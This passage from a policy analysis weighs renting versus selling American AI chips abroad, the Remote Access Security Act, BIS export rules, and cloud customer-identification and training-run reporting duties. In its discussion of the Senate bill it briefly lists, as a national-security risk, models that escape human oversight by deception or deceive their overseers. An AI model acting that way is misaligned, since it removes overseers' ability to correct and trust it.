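If providers can monitor their customers and cut them off, the US government has a reason to prefer that foreigners rent American chips rather than buy them. According to Heim and Egan's comment to BIS, the government can control an exported chip's first destination and first buyer, but has little control over its later resale or use. A cloud provider can recheck a customer's identity, see how much computing power the customer uses, and end the service at any time.

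Their comparison somewhat understates what the law can do about exported chips. The November 2026 rule can require a licence when a foreign data centre that already owns chips starts renting them to a Chinese company. But if the data centre ignores the rule, no American company can switch the chips off.

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (August 2025) applied the argument to China after Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20 chips there. RAND argued that renting would bring in more money, because Nvidia would sell the chips to American cloud companies, which would then earn rent on them. RAND also argued that renting would give the United States more bargaining power, since customers who buy chips replace them only every three or four years, while with rentals "every renewal becomes a negotiation opportunity".

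How easily a provider can cut off a customer depends on the length of the contract. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, longer than RAND expects a chip to stay in use. The provider could still cut off such a customer, but only by breaking the contract.

BIS's two 2026 rules moved partly in the opposite direction, towards allowing some chip sales to China and restricting rentals abroad. Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States, where RAND's argument is strongest.

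The clearest recommendation for other countries comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. In December 2025, it responded to a Commerce Department request for advice on the new American AI Exports Program, which supports sales of American AI technology abroad. IFP recommended that the programme explicitly include cloud services run by American companies, and ideally prioritise these services in countries that are not close US allies. It wrote that direct chip sales "surrender both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders". With cloud services, providers could identify customers, keep records of basic usage and revoke access.

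IFP also argued on commercial grounds that an American company can often serve a new customer from an existing data centre, while building a new one may take years. It added that customers who rent chips are more likely to use American software with them, which makes both harder for Chinese competitors to displace.

Some governments may not want to depend on machines that a foreign company can switch off. IFP suggests reassuring them by building data centres in their countries and offering confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. Confidential computing could prevent the provider from examining a suspicious customer's work, though the provider would still know how many chips the customer rented and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that the same technology could eventually let customers prove particular facts about a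 training run without revealing anything else.

Supporters of renting computing power to foreigners disagree about how much to offer. Egan wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, offer lesser amounts to other partners, and deny China any amount that would give it a meaningful military or strategic advantage. RAND would rent to China and rely on the option of cutting off access. In 2023, Heim and Egan took a position between these, proposing to bar companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions, from renting above the threshold without a licence. They opposed banning whole countries without evidence of a significant danger, since the government could impose such a ban quickly if needed.

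Tan writes that keeping Chinese customers on American clouds may also help US intelligence agencies follow the progress of Chinese developers, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government obtain information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan leaves open whether this benefit is worth the security risk, and suggests strict identity checks for companies linked to the Entity List, with audits of those that rent more than a set amount.

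When a customer rents computing power, only the cloud provider automatically gets information about the rental. According to Tan, cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they technically could. A reporting duty would require them to pass on what they know without waiting for an intelligence agency to ask about a particular customer.

The argument for renting out chips also applies to chips abroad, as long as an American company operates them and can switch them off. Whether that company must tell the US government who is using them depends on how far US law applies to its foreign subsidiary.

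## The case for refusing access instead of reporting it

The US government would learn from a report that a rival is training a model, but the report would not stop the training. By the time officials had checked the report and agreed on a response, the customer might have copied the finished parameters elsewhere, and no provider can take them back. Critics of relying on reporting alone therefore want the government to license access to the chips, so that certain customers can't start training without permission.

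Both parties in Congress support licensing. In the House debate of 12 January 2026, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, wanted BIS to have clear legal authority over remote access. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, its Republican chair, Tim Scott, called Chinese developers' use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "unacceptable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

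Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials gave a similar reason for the November 2026 rule, saying it would bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. IAPS argues that BIS needs authority over cloud services to close a gap through which China still gets advanced American computing power. The Washington advocacy group FDD Action makes the same comparison with physical chips as Huizenga in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

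In the House debate, members compared renting chips with buying them, and nobody discussed training reports. The objection to relying on reports follows from that comparison.

### Why treat renting like buying

A company in Shanghai that trains a model on 5,000 rented H100s in Malaysia gets the same model as if it had bought the chips and installed them at home. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, therefore told the House that the government should be able to control remote access to any technology whose export it can prohibit.

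Supporters of renting reply that a provider can cut off a customer's access, which a seller can't do once a chip has been exported. But this helps only if someone notices a dangerous run before it ends and has the power to stop it. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report the run to the Commerce Department, but its special measures allowed Commerce to restrict a customer only on evidence of cyberattacks. A government that wanted to act on training reports would need an additional power, which could closely resemble the licensing power that supporters of refusal want.

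The claim that Chinese companies "can't buy" the chips has become less accurate since January 2026, when BIS began considering licences to sell H200s to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, warns that these sales increase China's ability to develop better frontier models. Refusing rentals while approving sales would achieve less than refusing both.

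Refusal could still have a large effect. Chinese companies have rented restricted chips for years. iFlyTek, for example, used Nvidia A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. If King's lower estimate is right, rentals add more than 60 percent to China's own computing power and make up over a third of the total that Chinese companies use. But King counted rentals worldwide, so a rule that covers only data centres outside the United States could remove less than that share.

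Supporters can also argue that a limited licence duty is practical to enforce. It affects few customers, and BIS can stop a foreign operator that breaks the rules from buying more chips. An operator that wants to expand has good reason not to risk its chip supply for one tenant. Early reports that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips suggest that this threat works.

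However, BIS could use the same threat to enforce a reporting duty, by selling chips only to operators that agree to report large runs. Operators might also comply more willingly, because they wouldn't lose the customer by reporting honestly. The threat is weaker if operators can get chips illegally. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China.

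### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require a licence to provide remote access and punish violations, for instance by prohibiting a violator from using or renting out controlled chips over a network. Baumgartner gave the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. Commerce could require a licence if it determined that the access put national security at risk.

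The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the U.S. House of Representatives passed is much broader than the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in December 2025.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people from certain countries, including China, and foreign companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there |
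| Technology | Anything subject to the export control law | Items on BIS's control list that customers use through IaaS |
| Location of the customer | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Finding the Commerce Secretary must make | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" to either |
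| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The House version would let BIS require a licence for a French developer, although Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The House version could also apply to controlled software that a foreigner uses over the internet without renting any chips. IAPS prefers the Senate version's scope because it avoids regulating low-risk software services.

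The two versions also differ on how early BIS could act. Under the House's wording, a plausible future risk would be enough. The Senate's examples of a serious risk include training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, finds and exploits software weaknesses automatically, or escapes human oversight by deception. But the Senate's phrase "has demonstrated" suggests that Commerce would need evidence from actual use, so it might first have to find out what customers had trained. A reporting duty could supply some of that evidence.

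Neither version of the bill forces BIS to restrict rentals, although Amo said that the House bill "demands" action from the administration. Access falls under the law only if the Secretary finds a serious risk, so the Secretary could leave rentals unrestricted by never making that finding.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0. The full House passed it by 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, the latest stage listed in PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. No Senate vote was known as of early December. Unless both chambers pass the same text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

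Congress has shown more interest since the controversy over Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on 24 November that many Republicans were signalling support for tighter chip controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. That support may go to a new bill instead of this one.

### Whether the November 2026 rule made the Act unnecessary

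John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes". The rule already does what Baumgartner described in his example, at least for large clusters, but the Act would add several powers.

Most importantly, the November 2026 rule leaves Chinese developers free to rent chips in the United States. Both versions of the Act would let BIS control those rentals, because they regulate customers' access to chips as well as their movement.

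The Act would also give BIS a firmer legal basis abroad. When a foreign data centre starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company, BIS currently has to treat the change as a transfer. Latham & Watkins lawyers write that many people see a gap in BIS's authority over cloud computing. Under the Act, BIS could regulate the rental directly and would no longer need to explain how it fits with the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

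The House version would also make it harder for companies to plead ignorance. Its definition of remote access includes access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", whereas the November 2026 rule depends on knowledge. The bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged, so the difference would mainly affect civil penalties.

The Act wouldn't make the current restrictions permanent. BIS could still raise the rule's threshold or approve more licences, and the House version only requires BIS to keep two congressional committees informed. Supporters who distrust the administration's commitment to chip controls would need a bill that sets minimum restrictions.

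### Customer checks under a licensing system

Licensing still requires providers to identify their customers, because they have to know who is behind an account before they can either report a Chinese developer or refuse it access. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the Act to require more KYC checks. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises companies that they will need to verify customers and document individual transactions.

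Some supporters of refusal also want more information from providers. In June 2026, Moolenaar and the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow providers to report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce. Reporting would be voluntary, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Because the bill covers only suspected misuse, the government would still not learn about an ordinary frontier training run by a French company.

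### Replies to the case for refusal

Huang's main objection is that refused customers will buy from someone else. He told senators that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He has also said that restrictions could help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but people who don't care about Nvidia's sales also have a reason to worry about refused customers leaving. If a developer moves to a Chinese-owned cloud with Huawei chips, no American company has records of its training.

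The size of this loss depends on what the government would otherwise have learned. American cloud companies have no general duty to report training runs today, so refusing these customers mainly means losing the chance to require reports on them, along with whatever intelligence agencies already collect. The November 2026 rule also covers Malaysian or Norwegian clouds that use American chips, so a large Chinese customer cannot escape it just by leaving an American company. It has to find other chips, stay below the threshold, break the rule, or rent in the United States. Refusal would achieve little if Chinese companies saw domestic chips as a full replacement, but the large number of American chips they rent suggests that they don't yet.

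Another objection is that the restrictions miss dangerous training by anyone other than adversaries. The November 2026 rule does not require anyone to report an Emirati or French developer's run, and the Senate version of the Act would cover those developers only if they had a connection to a listed country. The House version could cover them, and BIS could perhaps make reports a condition of their licences. The Act's sponsors have not proposed this, and it would turn a law meant to deny adversaries access into a reporting scheme.

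Critics can also say that refusal serves competition with China more directly than safety. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar said the November 2026 rule would protect "America's lead in the AI race". Scott told the December hearing that losing the race was "not an option". The Senate bill does list safety concerns, such as models that deceive their overseers, but it would cover a company in Beijing that trained such a model and not one in Paris, though the model would be dangerous in either case.

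Refusal can still appeal to people who worry about AI more generally. Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said at the same hearing that she wanted to rein in unlimited AI development. She presented keeping American AI technology from China's military as a separate goal that people could support whatever their views on AI regulation.

### Knowing about training or preventing it

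These arguments stem from a disagreement about whether the government should try to learn about dangerous training by anyone or deny computing power to particular states. If a Chinese company rented 5,000 H100s abroad for 90 days, it could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent of peak throughput. That is well below the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, so a reporting scheme with that threshold would not cover the run, but the November 2026 rule would require a licence. The reporting scheme would cover a French company's run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations on chips in Virginia, but the rule would not.

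A government could pursue both aims by requiring licenses for Chinese customers and reports on everyone else. But when a Chinese developer applied to rent a large cluster, the government would still have to choose between monitoring its use and refusing access.

The best evidence for refusal would be a lasting fall in the computing power available to Chinese developers after 17 February 2027, when data centres that already serve them need licences to continue. A delay in Chinese models would be weaker evidence, since developers also become more efficient. If developers who lost access soon found as much capacity on Huawei or smuggled chips, the case for keeping them as visible customers would be stronger. The case for reporting in general would also be stronger if dangerous models started to come from countries the restrictions don't cover, or if officials showed they could use reports to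 intervene before a training run ended.

The China AI Power Report Act, which Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced in August 2026, could provide some of this evidence. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) says the bill would require yearly assessments of China's chips, data centres and computing capacity, and of attempts to evade export controls. The assessments would compare China with the United States and its partners, and the first would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. However, the bill would not require cloud providers to report individual training runs.

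## The case against identification and reporting duties

Many of the companies that would have to identify and report customers oppose the requirement. BIS received nearly 500 comments on its 2024 proposal, according to *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman). In their comments, cloud companies, trade associations and privacy groups argued that the duties would cost too much, endanger privacy, drive away foreign customers and mostly affect people who never train a large model.

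Opinion had been more mixed in 2021, when BIS asked for comments on Trump's order. According to BIS's summary, commenters generally supported checking the identity of all prospective customers, and many wanted record-keeping duties to cover a broad range of services. Others warned about costs, evasion and lost business. Biden's order then added training reports, which the industry had not yet commented on.

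### What compliance would cost

The government and the industry disagree about how many firms the rule would affect and how much work each check would take.

| | BIS's estimate | Industry's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | 25 to 1,837 | Possibly more than 17,000 |
| Checking one customer | 20 minutes, or $39 | $500 to $4,500, if it costs as much as at a bank |
| Yearly cost to all firms | $270,672 to $171.7 million | $2.5 billion |

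The first two industry figures come from i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), filed on behalf of mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, data centres and similar firms. The coalition counted every American firm in the census category for hosting and data processing, and took the cost of a check from a 2022 survey of banks. BIS assumed that a provider would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. For a provider with 1,000, the checks would cost $39,000 a year at BIS's cost per check and $500,000 to $4.5 million at the banks'.

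The $2.5 billion estimate comes from SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies (SIIA 2024). SIIA calculated that American banks spent $25 billion on know-your-customer compliance in 2019, about 5.2 percent of their revenue, and applied that percentage to the $48.6 billion revenue of American IaaS providers.

Both comparisons with banks probably exaggerate the cost. The bank reviews in i2Coalition's survey took 31 to 210 days each, much longer than a bank takes to check an ordinary personal account. SIIA's source for the $25 billion is an article on fighting financial crime, so the figure may include other work, such as watching for suspicious payments. But BIS's figure is probably too low, and nobody has measured the real cost, since SIIA knew of no major IaaS provider anywhere with a comparable identification program.

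The estimate for small firms is more persuasive. A member of i2Coalition calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. Such a company usually collects only the information it needs to bill customers when they sign up. It would have to hire a vendor to check identity documents, rebuild the sign-up process around those checks, and store the results securely. If the firm spreads $1 million over ten years at BIS's 7 percent discount rate, the setup alone costs about $140,000 a year, compared with an average of $93,000 per firm for all costs in BIS's highest estimate.

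BIS considered exempting small firms, but decided that attackers could use even a small provider to reach critical networks. It instead offered American resellers the option of adopting their supplier's program. i2Coalition worried that resellers would then have to share their customer lists with suppliers, who might use the lists to compete. That worry seems overstated for ordinary identity records, since the proposal let resellers keep their own files.

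In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA points out that several providers give small businesses and charities free protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. CCIA expected the providers to withdraw many of these services if they had to check every new user's identity.

For a provider serving a frontier developer, even a $4,500 check would be negligible beside the price of the training run.

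### Privacy and European law

Providers would have had to question Americans as well as foreigners to tell them apart. CDT (2024), a Washington group that campaigns for privacy online, noted that a driver's licence would not be enough proof, because foreign visitors can get one. That leaves passports, green cards and possibly birth certificates. CDT expected many providers to keep copies in case of an audit, and asked BIS to make them destroy the copies promptly after the check. BIS had asked for advice on deleting the documents but had not proposed to require it.

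The main complaint about the effect on foreign customers was that providers would keep their data for two years after an account closed. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use, and CDT considered the two rules inconsistent. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies including Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, proposed a limit of 90 days. BIS had replied to similar concerns in 2021 that either the law did not protect the data or an exemption applied, but it did not name the exemptions.

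SIIA feared a wider dispute with Europe. Many companies rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework to move personal data across the Atlantic, and the European Court of Justice struck down its predecessor in 2020 because US law didn't adequately protect Europeans' data. Requiring providers to give customer records to the US government without a court order would give the framework's opponents a new argument against it.

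Someone could also steal the records, or another government could demand them. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warned that collecting so much personal data would attract hackers and government orders, and could harm civil society groups. CCIA added that other governments might copy the rule to identify dissidents and journalists.

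Most of these concerns are weaker when the customer is training a frontier model. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so for a corporate developer it would mainly cover details about owners, managers and contacts. A dissident who rents a small server to publish a website has much more to fear from an identity check than a company that rents 50,000 chips.

### Reports without a subpoena

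A different privacy objection applies even to the largest customers. Under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law, companies that offer computing or storage to the public may not give customer records to the government unless it uses the proper legal process or an exception applies. BSA set out what the government needs for each kind of record:

- a subpoena for basic details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment
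- a court order for most other records about the customer
- a warrant for the content of communications

The 2024 proposal would have made providers report many of these basic details without a subpoena whenever a foreigner trained a covered model. Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that this conflicted with that act. Their view carries some weight because Litt was formerly the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and Salgado had handled law enforcement requests at Google. CDT argued that the president's general emergency powers could not override such a specific statute.

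CDT found no such conflict in the identification duties, since a provider can keep a record without disclosing it. The objection therefore applies only to reporting. A high threshold does not resolve it, because the Act protects each customer's records regardless of how many customers are reported.

Congress could solve the problem by amending the Act. The Act also allows disclosure with consent, so a provider might ask large customers to agree to reports in their contracts. Courts might not accept that consent if customers must give it to get the service. BSA suggested avoiding the issue by having customers report their own training runs.

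### Whether foreign customers would leave

Amazon Web Services told BIS that the proposal could drive customers to foreign cloud companies or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). BSA argued that a new customer may choose a foreign competitor if an American provider makes them wait for an identity check and the competitor doesn't.

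AI developers have more confidential information to protect than most cloud customers. SIIA said developers treat their training methods as trade secrets and would be reluctant to reveal them to a cloud provider, let alone to a foreign government. CTA (2024), which represents consumer technology companies, added that foreign governments building AI on American clouds might object on grounds of digital sovereignty, meaning control over their own data and technology.

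Some of this opposition came from abroad. In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), the Japanese electronics industry's association, a body representing German industry and nine other groups warned that training reports would undermine trust in American providers. They asked BIS to consider limiting the reports to customers from "countries of concern". That would reassure Japanese and German companies, but it would leave frontier training runs by developers from allied countries unreported.

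The trade associations did not estimate how many customers would leave. The reporting duty never took effect, so at most a few of the customers who have moved since may have left because they expected it.

Foreign distrust of American clouds has other causes:

- **Existing legal demands.** The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Balsillie Papers (2026), a Canadian series, reports that over 80 percent of Canada's cloud services rely on foreign infrastructure, and warns that keeping the data in Canada doesn't protect it from such demands.
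- **The power to cut customers off.** Lawfare describes European fears of a "kill switch", since Washington can use sanctions or export controls to make American companies stop serving a customer.

Governments have responded by demanding that servers be both located in the country and run by local companies, which *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) calls "data localization squared". At least one prominent customer, the International Criminal Court, has begun to leave an American product. It confirmed in October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft Office with open-source software, according to the AI vendor Melious. The decision followed a dispute over the loss of a Microsoft service at the court and was unrelated to reporting duties or rented chips.

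A reporting duty could still make this distrust worse. Under the CLOUD Act, authorities have to ask for particular data, whereas a provider would report every covered training run automatically. But a reported customer keeps its access to chips, so customers who fear a kill switch have more reason to object to licensing than to reporting. Canada's continued reliance on foreign infrastructure also suggests that worried customers don't leave quickly. A frontier developer could leave only if another company could offer it enough chips.

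### A rule that covered almost everyone

Critics also complained that BIS would make providers check vast numbers of customers to find a few dangerous ones. The i2Coalition feared that the definition of IaaS could cover blogging platforms and online folders for family photos. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) raised a similar objection on behalf of consumers.

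The breadth made more sense for BIS's original purpose, because a hacker may need only one small server. But many critics doubted that identity checks would work even for that purpose. They cited *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), in which NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce such abuse. One reason is that criminals can use false or stolen identities.

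Several critics preferred the proposal's exemption for providers with an abuse deterrence program, but wanted BIS to make it more dependable. The draft set no deadline for BIS to decide on an application, and CCIA noted that a provider could not appeal if BIS revoked its exemption. CCIA therefore expected many companies to set up identification programs instead.

The duty to report training had a different problem with breadth. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data. SIIA said this might include fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model for a particular task. A duty to report transactions that "could result" in training a covered model might apply to almost any large rental, because the customer could decide to train a model later. Wilson Sonsini warned that BIS might receive reports on nearly every foreigner training a model if it defined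 the covered models broadly.

BIS could have prevented this by setting a high threshold in its later technical conditions. But i2Coalition argued that BIS could not lawfully add those conditions as an interpretation, without another round of comments, because they would determine what providers had to do. BIS's own description of the conditions as "binding" supports that argument.

### Checking only the largest customers

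Some critics would accept a much narrower duty. BSA wrote that know-your-customer rules "can play an important role" if they concentrate on the most capable models. It proposed requiring reports only on foreign customers with access to a very large, defined amount of computing power, and suggested Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft also asked for targeted checks, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). SIIA wanted criteria that a provider can observe itself, such as the amount of computing power and type of equipment a customer uses.

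NetChoice (2024), an association of online businesses, accepted targeted identity checks on high-risk foreign customers. But it thought providers should report only known or suspected misuse, not legitimate training, even of very large models.

No one has published a count of the customers BSA's threshold would cover, but King's estimates give a rough ceiling for Chinese customers. A developer whose chips run at 40 percent of peak speed needs about 32,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. King estimated that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s worldwide. If they used all of them for runs of this size, they could carry out about 20 at a time, or roughly 80 a year, at the lower estimate and about 280 at a time at the upper one.

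The real number must be far lower, since customers also use rented chips for experiments, smaller models and answering users' questions. Developers from other countries would add to it, but the total would still be tiny compared with the number of identity checks under the 2024 proposal, which would be about 1.8 million a year on BIS's highest assumptions (1,837 firms with 1,000 new accounts each).

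The narrower duty would do almost nothing to stop hackers who rent small servers. BSA also conceded that a threshold would miss powerful smaller models and cover some customers who use many chips for other purposes.

Another weakness of BSA's plan for customers to report themselves is that providers would confirm only that a customer had notified the government, without sending their own figures for comparison. A developer could then report a smaller run than it planned, and officials might not find out unless they suspected something and obtained the provider's records through legal process. The government could reduce this risk by requiring providers to keep records of large customers' use. This would not conflict with the Stored Communications Act as long as providers did not disclose the records voluntarily.

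BSA, SIIA and the joint letter asked BIS to separate the training reports from the identity checks and reconsider each on its own. Instead, Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks. BSA would have accepted training reports for the largest runs.

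## Whether US law reaches a data centre abroad

Even a duty limited to the largest training runs must apply to a company that US law can bind. An American company may own the equipment in a data centre abroad while a local subsidiary runs it and signs the customer contracts. The US government can use emergency powers to demand information from American companies, or export controls to regulate the chips. The two bodies of law differ in which data centres they cover and what information the government gets.

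### Who counts as the provider

In its 2024 proposal, BIS defined the service more broadly than the company that had to file reports. A "US IaaS product" was any infrastructure service "owned by any United States person" or operated on American territory, so a service in Malaysia could qualify if an American company owned it. But the duties fell on the "US IaaS provider", which had to be a US person, and BIS stated that this did not include a US provider's foreign subsidiary. Such a subsidiary could therefore offer a US IaaS product from a data centre abroad without having to file reports itself.

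BIS excluded foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued in 2021 that covering them would go beyond Trump's order. The exclusion appears in BIS's explanation rather than in the draft regulation, but deleting it would have changed little, because the draft counts a company as a US person only if it is organised under US law, and includes its foreign branches. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, usually organised under local law. An American company's branch in Frankfurt would have had to report a large training run, but its German subsidiary would not.

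Whether US law reaches a data centre abroad depends largely on which company sells the service. If customers in Malaysia sign with the American parent, and a local subsidiary only owns the building and employs the technicians, the parent is the provider. If they sign with the subsidiary, the parent may have no duty. Selling through a subsidiary is common. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, names a Luxembourg company as the seller for customers in most of Europe. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin read the proposal as covering training outside the United States on an American provider's platform. That reading is correct if the American company sells the service itself, but too broad if a subsidiary does.

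Commerce might still have learned about a subsidiary's customers by treating the subsidiary as a reseller. A reseller holds an account with its American provider, and BIS defined an account as a formal business relationship with recorded transactions. A Malaysian subsidiary that buys capacity from its parent and sells it to local customers seems to fit that definition. The parent would then have had to make the subsidiary identify its customers and report their large training runs. The argument is weaker if the subsidiary owns its chips and takes only software and a brand name from the parent. BIS did not explain whether arrangements within a corporate group counted as accounts.

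Read literally, the draft reporting duty might also have required an American parent to report a training run that it knew about at its Malaysian subsidiary, but BIS probably did not intend this. Under the draft, each US IaaS provider had to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction, and the definition of a covered transaction did not require the provider to be a party to it. An American parent that also rents out chips in Virginia is a US provider. But the same reading would have required it to report a run that it knew about at a competitor, which BIS can hardly have intended. Biden's order and BIS's explanation both describe transactions in which the provider itself takes part.

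The draft also did little to stop an American company from moving its contracts to a subsidiary to avoid reporting. BIS defined a transaction to include arrangements designed to evade the special measures, but did not mention those designed to evade the reporting duty.

### Emergency powers follow the company and export controls follow the chip

BIS based the 2024 proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the reporting duty would have applied to American companies wherever they sold their services and whatever chips they used. An American provider that rented out Chinese chips in Chile, for example, would have had to report a large training run there. The government could also have required reports from companies that did not need a licence or any other benefit from it.

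US export controls can apply to a chip even after it leaves the country, because they cover re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) as well as shipments from the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, so BIS also relies on the foreign direct product rule. This rule can subject an item made abroad to US export regulations because its maker used American technology, software or equipment. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a different BIS rule, gives the example of a foreign chip made with American equipment, which can need a licence if the buyer is an affiliate of a restricted company. A non-American chip supplier faces the same liability. The foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

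BIS can therefore regulate a chip held by a company that has no American owners, staff or customers. But it can get information about that company's customers only through licences and exemptions for the chip. It can ask questions in a licence application, attach conditions to the licence, or make an exemption depend on reports. In opinions issued in 2009 and 2014, BIS treated renting computing power as outside the export regulations, and the November rule changed that only in part. If a cloud company needs no licence and claims no exemption, BIS has no comparable way to make it report a customer's training run.

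The two regimes define knowledge the same way but apply the definition to different facts. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider had to know that a transaction could result in a foreign person training a covered model. Under § 744.24, the person who ships the chips or changes their use has to know that the data centre will serve a large customer from China or another listed place, but not what that customer will train. For licences that depend only on the destination, such as those for Malaysia, knowledge of the customers is irrelevant.

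Suppliers also have to check who is buying the chips. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that the older licence requirement for buyers from Macau and Country Group D:5 applies in every destination outside the United States. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, advises exporters in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* to find out where a customer and its parent are headquartered before shipping. This check identifies a data centre's owner but doesn't show whom the owner will serve in the future.

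It can also matter which company in a group knows about a training run. The Malaysian subsidiary's sales staff may know that a customer is about to start a large run when nobody at the American parent does. A reporting duty on the parent would then fail unless the parent required the subsidiary to tell it. Section 744.24 avoids this problem for Chinese customers because the subsidiary itself needs a licence if it changes the use of the chips.

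### What the host country allows

A foreign subsidiary has to obey the law where it operates, and that law may prevent it from telling its parent or the US government about a customer. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, unless the company has another legal ground for the transfer. But the number of operations in a training run and the dates of the run are not personal data.

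Commerce could therefore get a useful report even if the subsidiary withheld every individual's details. The 2024 draft did not allow for that, because it required beneficial owners' names and the provider had to certify that the report was complete.

A provider may have trouble getting ownership data. Parker Poe warns that the GDPR and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the data BIS requires under its rule on affiliates. This obstacle is a bigger problem for reporting than for licensing. Under a licensing rule, an operator that cannot establish who owns a customer can refuse to serve it, which still keeps the chips away from a possible Chinese developer. If an operator under a reporting duty refuses the customer, the customer may train elsewhere and the government learns nothing.

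Some governments want a local company to run the cloud, especially for public services. In such a "sovereign cloud", an American company may supply the technology while a local partner controls access to customers' data. Microsoft opened such a service in Germany in 2016, with a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary as trustee. Under a strict contract, the American company might know how many chips a site contains and how heavily customers use them, but not who the customers are or what they run.

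Such contracts make it hard to tell whether a company meets the knowledge standard, which also covers deliberate avoidance of the facts. A company that gave up access to satisfy a host government could argue that it had not deliberately avoided learning about any particular customer. BIS did not discuss these contracts in its 2024 proposal.

Governments could remove some of these conflicts by agreement, but for the November 2026 rule the US government has so far relied on threats. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that Commerce would look for countries that tolerate evasion and would consider responding with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the export control system. Commerce could also put foreign companies that take part on the Entity List. These threats give Malaysia a reason to help keep Chinese developers off restricted chips, but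 not to let a cloud company give the US government information about a French developer.

### Four data centres

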